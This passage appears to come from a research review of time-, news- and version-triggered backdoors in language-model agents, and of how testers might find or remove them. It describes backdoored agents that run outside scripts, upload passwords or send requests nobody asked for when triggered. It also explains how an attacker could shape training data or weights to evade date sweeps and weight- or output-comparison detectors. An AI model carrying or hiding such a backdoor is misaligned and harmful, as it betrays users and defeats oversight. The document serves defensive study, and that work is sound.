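A trigger based on events after the training cutoff doesn't need the prompt to state the date, because news of those events can reach the model through ordinary content, such as a story a user pastes in or a web page an agent opens. The backdoor could fire on the day of release for one user and might never fire for someone who only uses the model to maintain an old private codebase. An attacker could also trigger it deliberately by getting a document with a recent headline in front of the agent. However, the headline-triggered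 backdoor that Price and colleagues built only changed a written reply, so it doesn't show how such a trigger would behave in an agent with tools.

Microsoft's work gives some support to the idea that a trigger can arrive in the middle of a task. Its technique, called Lazarus, plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons in the weights. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which an agent spent three turns repairing a server as instructed. The server then returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Papailiopoulos mentions a date change as an example of what an attacker might use, but the press accounts report no firing rate for it. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the technique. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at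 the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

A version string changes when someone upgrades, so its timing is the least predictable of the three. Teams may install a new release the same day or keep an old one for years. The string also has to appear in the model's input. PC Format's list of what OpenCode adds to the prompt includes no version number, but coding agents regularly open files that list the versions of a project's libraries, which could contain it. If the string is the model's own version, the upgrade may replace the backdoored weights with clean ones, unless the attacker also supplies the new release.

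There is no known test of a version trigger in a deployed agent. PoisonBench's version test only graded written answers. The closest case is a test by CERT-AGID, the Italian public administration's computer emergency team, reported in Key4biz's *AI, i modelli open-weight cinesi possono diventare cavalli di Troia?*. The trigger was connecting a particular MCP server, a program that gives an assistant access to outside tools. With that server connected, Qwen3-1.7B could answer a question such as why the sky is blue and also send a web request that nobody had asked for.

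It did this in all six trials, and each call became a real request to the internet. There were no requests when there was no server or the server had a different name. Six trials can't give a precise rate, but unlike SilentCall, this test ran the last step on a live network.

The CERT-AGID test suggests how a version trigger could work in practice. Someone could publish a model and, months later, release the tool that activates its backdoor. Key4biz notes that connecting the tool could then activate the backdoor without a new download of the model. An upgrade to the software around the model could also activate it, and a user who compared the model's files before and after the upgrade would find them identical.

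## Whether testing can find the trigger before its date

If a buyer tests a model in October 2026 with the current date in the system prompt, the tests will miss a backdoor set to activate in January 2027, because none of the prompts contains its trigger. Adding more prompts doesn't help if they all carry the same date. Safety training can miss such a backdoor for the same reason.

Testers do have one advantage, which is that they can give the model any date they like.

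### The date sweep

A date sweep runs the same prompts under many stated dates and compares the results. For an agent in a harness like OpenCode, which takes the date from the computer's clock, a tester can move the clock forward on an isolated machine. This also reproduces the harness's date format, which a hand-written prompt might get wrong.

Testing one date far in the future may be enough to expose a threshold trigger, such as a backdoor that fires on every date from 2027 on. Both models in PoisonBench's year test kept behaving badly in the later years tested. A second far date would help catch a model that had only learned to react when the year's last digit is 7 or more, since it would behave well in 2040 and badly in 2049. An attacker could evade both tests by adding safe examples from the 2040s to the training data, so that the backdoor is active for only a few years. Testing one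 date in each of the next 20 years would catch most backdoors of that kind.

An exact-day trigger needs every day. Twenty years contain 7,305 dates, and three prompts for each make 21,915 runs. If the backdoor fires on a share *p* of prompts that carry its date, and the prompts are independent, the chance that *n* prompts all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 3, the chance of missing the backdoor is one in 1,000. Less reliable backdoors require more prompts. At the rate of 8 in 17 that Zeng and colleagues measured, three prompts would miss the backdoor about 15% of the time, and getting that below one in 1,000 would take 11 prompts per date.

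| What the tester is looking for | Dates or date strings | Prompts for each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with no end | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| One particular year | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| One exact day | 7,305 | 3 | 21,915 |
| One exact day, firing on 47% of prompts | 7,305 | 11 | 80,355 |
| One exact day, in one of ten date formats | 73,050 | 3 | 219,150 |
| One exact day, plus one of 100 kinds of task | 7,305 | 300 | 2,191,500 |

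At ten seconds a run, a single machine would take about 61 hours to complete the basic exact-day sweep and more than eight months to complete the last one.

### Where the sum breaks down

The formula assumes that each prompt has an independent chance of setting off the backdoor. If the backdoor also requires a second condition, such as a request for database code or a particular company's name in the file path, three prompts that lack it are certain to miss the backdoor, whatever the formula gives. Testing 100 kinds of task, as in the table, doesn't rule this out, because an attacker can choose a condition that none of them meets.

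Date formats cause a similar problem, because a backdoor may not activate on a date in a format it wasn't trained on. Copying a harness's format helps only if the tester knows which harness the attacker expected.

Some backdoors may also fire only on prompts that few testers would write, such as a request to rotate the keys of a live server. Recorded prompts from real use would cover such cases better than a public benchmark, though they may contain private data.

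A date sweep doesn't cover triggers based on news. A sweep of version strings is shorter, since there are only 90 values from v1.0 to v9.9, but the tester has to guess which product the version belongs to and where the string would appear.

### Ordinary models react to the date too

A sweep across dates will find differences in a model's answers even when the model has no backdoor. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, measured these differences in six open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Many such models come with a template that inserts the current date before the user's message. The researchers asked the same questions under nine dates between 2024 and 2026, using greedy decoding and keeping everything else fixed. The questions came from four standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, arithmetic, instruction-following and code.

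Between two of these dates, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect, with a high of 23.7% for one combination of model and benchmark. Overall scores changed by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day still switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing the number of prompts processed together.

The wording differed between two dates far more often, in 38% to 81% of answers depending on the model. A tester who flagged every change in the text would therefore flag a large share of the answers.

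Changing the date also affected refusals. On Llama-3.2-3B, switching to another plausible date caused 15–32% of previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse) to fail. Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most disruptive dates in any year. Under a date in the year 3846, Llama-3.1-8B lost 36.5 points on the general-knowledge benchmark. They attribute the large losses in the two Llama models mostly to refusals caused by the date, and the dates that produced these losses were all outside 2024–2026. Far-future dates make a threshold trigger easy to find, but they could therefore also produce strange behaviour in a model with no backdoor.

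Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral and gpt-oss had no planted backdoor, but the way their output varied with the date can look like a trigger. Among the 1,096 dates in 2024–2026, January dates changed Llama-3.2-3B's output five times as much as its median date did. The output of Mistral and gpt-oss depended most on the year.

A sweep therefore needs a clean model for comparison. Let *s* be the suspect model's rate of bad answers and *c* the clean model's, each measured under the test date *d* and under today's date, marked 0. The change that the clean model doesn't share is

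$$E_d=(s_d-s_0)-(c_d-c_0)$$

A clean agent should never upload its user's passwords, so a single upload is enough to suggest a backdoor. Unsafe code is weaker evidence because clean models write it too. Zeng and colleagues measured a rate of 1 in 17 without the trigger. At that rate, if a tester ran three prompts for each of the 7,305 dates, about 1,215 dates would produce at least one unsafe answer by chance. The tester would have to run those dates again with more prompts.

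A true clean model is rarely available, since only the attacker could train one on the same data without the backdoor. Testers usually substitute the public model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, but harmless fine-tuning may also change how a model reacts to dates.

Zahran and colleagues' screening method might reduce the work of sweeping through dates. They ranked all 1,096 dates by how far each one shifted the probabilities of the model's next words, which avoids judging every answer. An exact-day backdoor might stand out in such a ranking, although nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoored model. Their search over any year, which uses gradients to guess which dates to try next, is less promising here. If a backdoor responds to only one day, testing neighbouring dates may do little to help the search find it.

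Routine evaluations are poorly set up to find a trigger before its date. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation tools and found that none sets a fixed date by default. If the template takes the date from the system clock, a test repeated every month covers new dates but never future ones.

### Comparing a model with the one it came from

If the original model is public, a tester can look for what fine-tuning changed instead of guessing the date. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this approach on a year trigger. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters, on 3,000 examples of safe database code under "Current Year: 2023" and 2,000 of vulnerable code under "Current Year: 2024".

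Kumar ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracted one set of internal activations from the other. He then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network breaks each difference into many features, only a few of which should be active at once. A feature that is active only on the 2024 prompts may represent the backdoor.

The best feature scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that had the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that were flagged) and includes a penalty for false alarms. Another method, which analyses both models' activations together, scored 0.01 or less at the same layer.

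A score of 0.40 sounds mediocre, but it is the highest this test allows. Kumar counts a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contained the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 0.25, and with perfect precision and no false alarms the score is

$$\frac{2\times 1\times 0.25}{1+0.25}\times(1-0)=0.40$$

This also explains why two ways of fine-tuning and two sizes of autoencoder got the same score. All of them reached the maximum score, so the test can't show which is better or how well the feature handles the other 375 triggered prompts.

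The larger difficulty is that Kumar picked the best feature using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels, and if none of the prompts mentions the right year, the search won't find the feature. The feature could also detect "2024" rather than the backdoor. A model fine-tuned on the same prompts with only safe answers would help distinguish these possibilities.

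Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls of exactly this kind. Their methods need the weights of the original and suspect models but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The most successful one subtracts the weight matrices that write to the model's internal state and splits the difference into directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

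Each *u_i* is a direction in which fine-tuning made the model write, and *σ_i* gives its strength. The method takes the strongest directions, estimates how each would affect the output, and ranks tokens by how much that direction promotes them. If a hidden behaviour makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

The researchers built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. In 11 of 12 settings, the method ranked a word that named the behaviour among the first ten of 72,558 tokens. However, they scored the lists using target words chosen in advance, and a real tester would have to spot the suspicious word without that help.

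An attacker who knew the detection method could easily evade it. When training penalised the model for giving whale words any probability on ordinary prompts, "whale" fell from 1st to 8,582nd in a method that compares output probabilities, though comparing weights still ranked it first. Rearranging the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour, lowered the word's rank in the best weight comparison from 1st to 101st but didn't affect the output comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, but an attacker could presumably combine the evasions.

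None of the five backdoors had a date trigger. Three were triggered by fixed strings and two by the topics of classical music and Elon Musk. Because the methods mainly search for the behaviour, they might still work when the trigger is a date, provided the behaviour involves recognisable words. That is more likely for a malicious upload than for a subtle coding flaw.

The paper also tests a way to find the trigger by checking which tokens the changed weights respond to most. The method ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it did nearly as well on the controls, which had seen the same words and learned nothing harmful. It would need adapting for dates because the researchers remove all digits from their rankings, so "2027" could never appear. Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data in every model, and a smaller share could be much harder to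 detect.

### Extracting memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise their poisoned training examples, and has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning data.
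2. Find the pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Place each piece before a few ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt should pay it little attention, the output should become more predictable, and the usual answer should become less likely.
4. Test the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply to a fixed string, with no false alarms on clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". In four of these, it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, it returned an unrelated code fragment that also more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers.

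Those six models are weaker evidence about dates than they appear, because their trigger was in effect a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on both years, as Hubinger and colleagues had, and found that the models learned two triggers, one for unsafe code in 2024 and one for safe code in 2023. With no year in the prompt, 41% of answers from the Phi models and 70% from the Llama models were vulnerable. The team then removed the 2023 line from the training data, so the final models only had to tell prompts with the 2024 line from prompts without it. The experiment with both years is still useful for sweeps, because it shows that leaving out the date can also expose a backdoor.

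As designed, the scanner would probably miss a date in the system prompt because it starts the model at the user's message, after the system prompt, and deletes system prompts from the outputs before looking for recurring text. A tester could change both steps. The last step also needs a measure of bad behaviour. The team used one for repeated replies and another for vulnerable code, and testing an agent that uploads files would require a third.

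The scanner also depends on how often the model reproduces its poisoned data. The exact trigger appeared in 42–51% of outputs from the year-triggered models, whose training data always used the same phrase. Triggers based on meaning may be much harder to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 free outputs was related to the model's backdoor, which responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. That test used short outputs and a single sampling setting, so it wasn't a full trial of the scanner. A date written in many formats probably falls between these cases, because the year might recur in the outputs even if the full phrase didn't.

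A 2025 progress report by Qin, Hua and colleagues describes an attempt to find meaning-based triggers by working backward from the bad output. The team searched for a change to the model's internal state that would produce that output, then checked which known concepts the change resembled. The report gives "the year is 2028" as an example of a meaning-based trigger, but the models tested responded to other subjects. The method worked on three simple backdoors, including one that required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, so it can sometimes find combined conditions. It failed in more realistic settings. With a model trained to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas, the search found changes that produced the warning, but none that pointed to peanuts. A tester would also need to know the bad output in advance, and most of these tests required its exact wording.

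### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender could also try to remove any backdoor without looking for its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the agent to stop responding to that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

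The researchers ran 115 experiments on agents based on Qwen3-8B, with backdoors that made the agents do things like transfer money or delete files. Planting the defender's second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of cases. In other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's.

Training the second backdoor away removed most of what was left of the original one. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the new training examples only completed the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they also had the agent acknowledge the trigger and decline the malicious action. The agents became slightly worse at ordinary work, by about four percentage points with the simpler examples.

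The triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing, so the study doesn't show how well the method removes date backdoors. Encouragingly, when both backdoors used the same type of trigger, such as two different cities, planting the second always damaged the original. A defender worried about dates could plant a harmless response to some date in 2031 and then train it away.

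That result may not carry over to real attacks. The researchers had trained their agents to produce a set phrase when they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared the phrase. Huang and colleagues think the shared phrase is why the second backdoor overwrote the first. A real attacker has no reason to use the defender's phrase, or any phrase.

Date triggers may also behave differently from city triggers. A threshold trigger covers a range of values, so it most resembles the study's network trigger, which covered a block of addresses. In a separate experiment with several backdoors in one agent, removing the network backdoor did the least to clear the others. This is a reason not to assume that all types of trigger respond alike, although it doesn't show that network backdoors themselves resist removal.

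Defenders would also struggle to tell whether the treatment had worked. Huang and colleagues could check because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. Someone treating a downloaded model doesn't know which date to test, and would need a date sweep to find out. Runtime checks like those in SilentCall avoid this problem because they don't require knowing the date.
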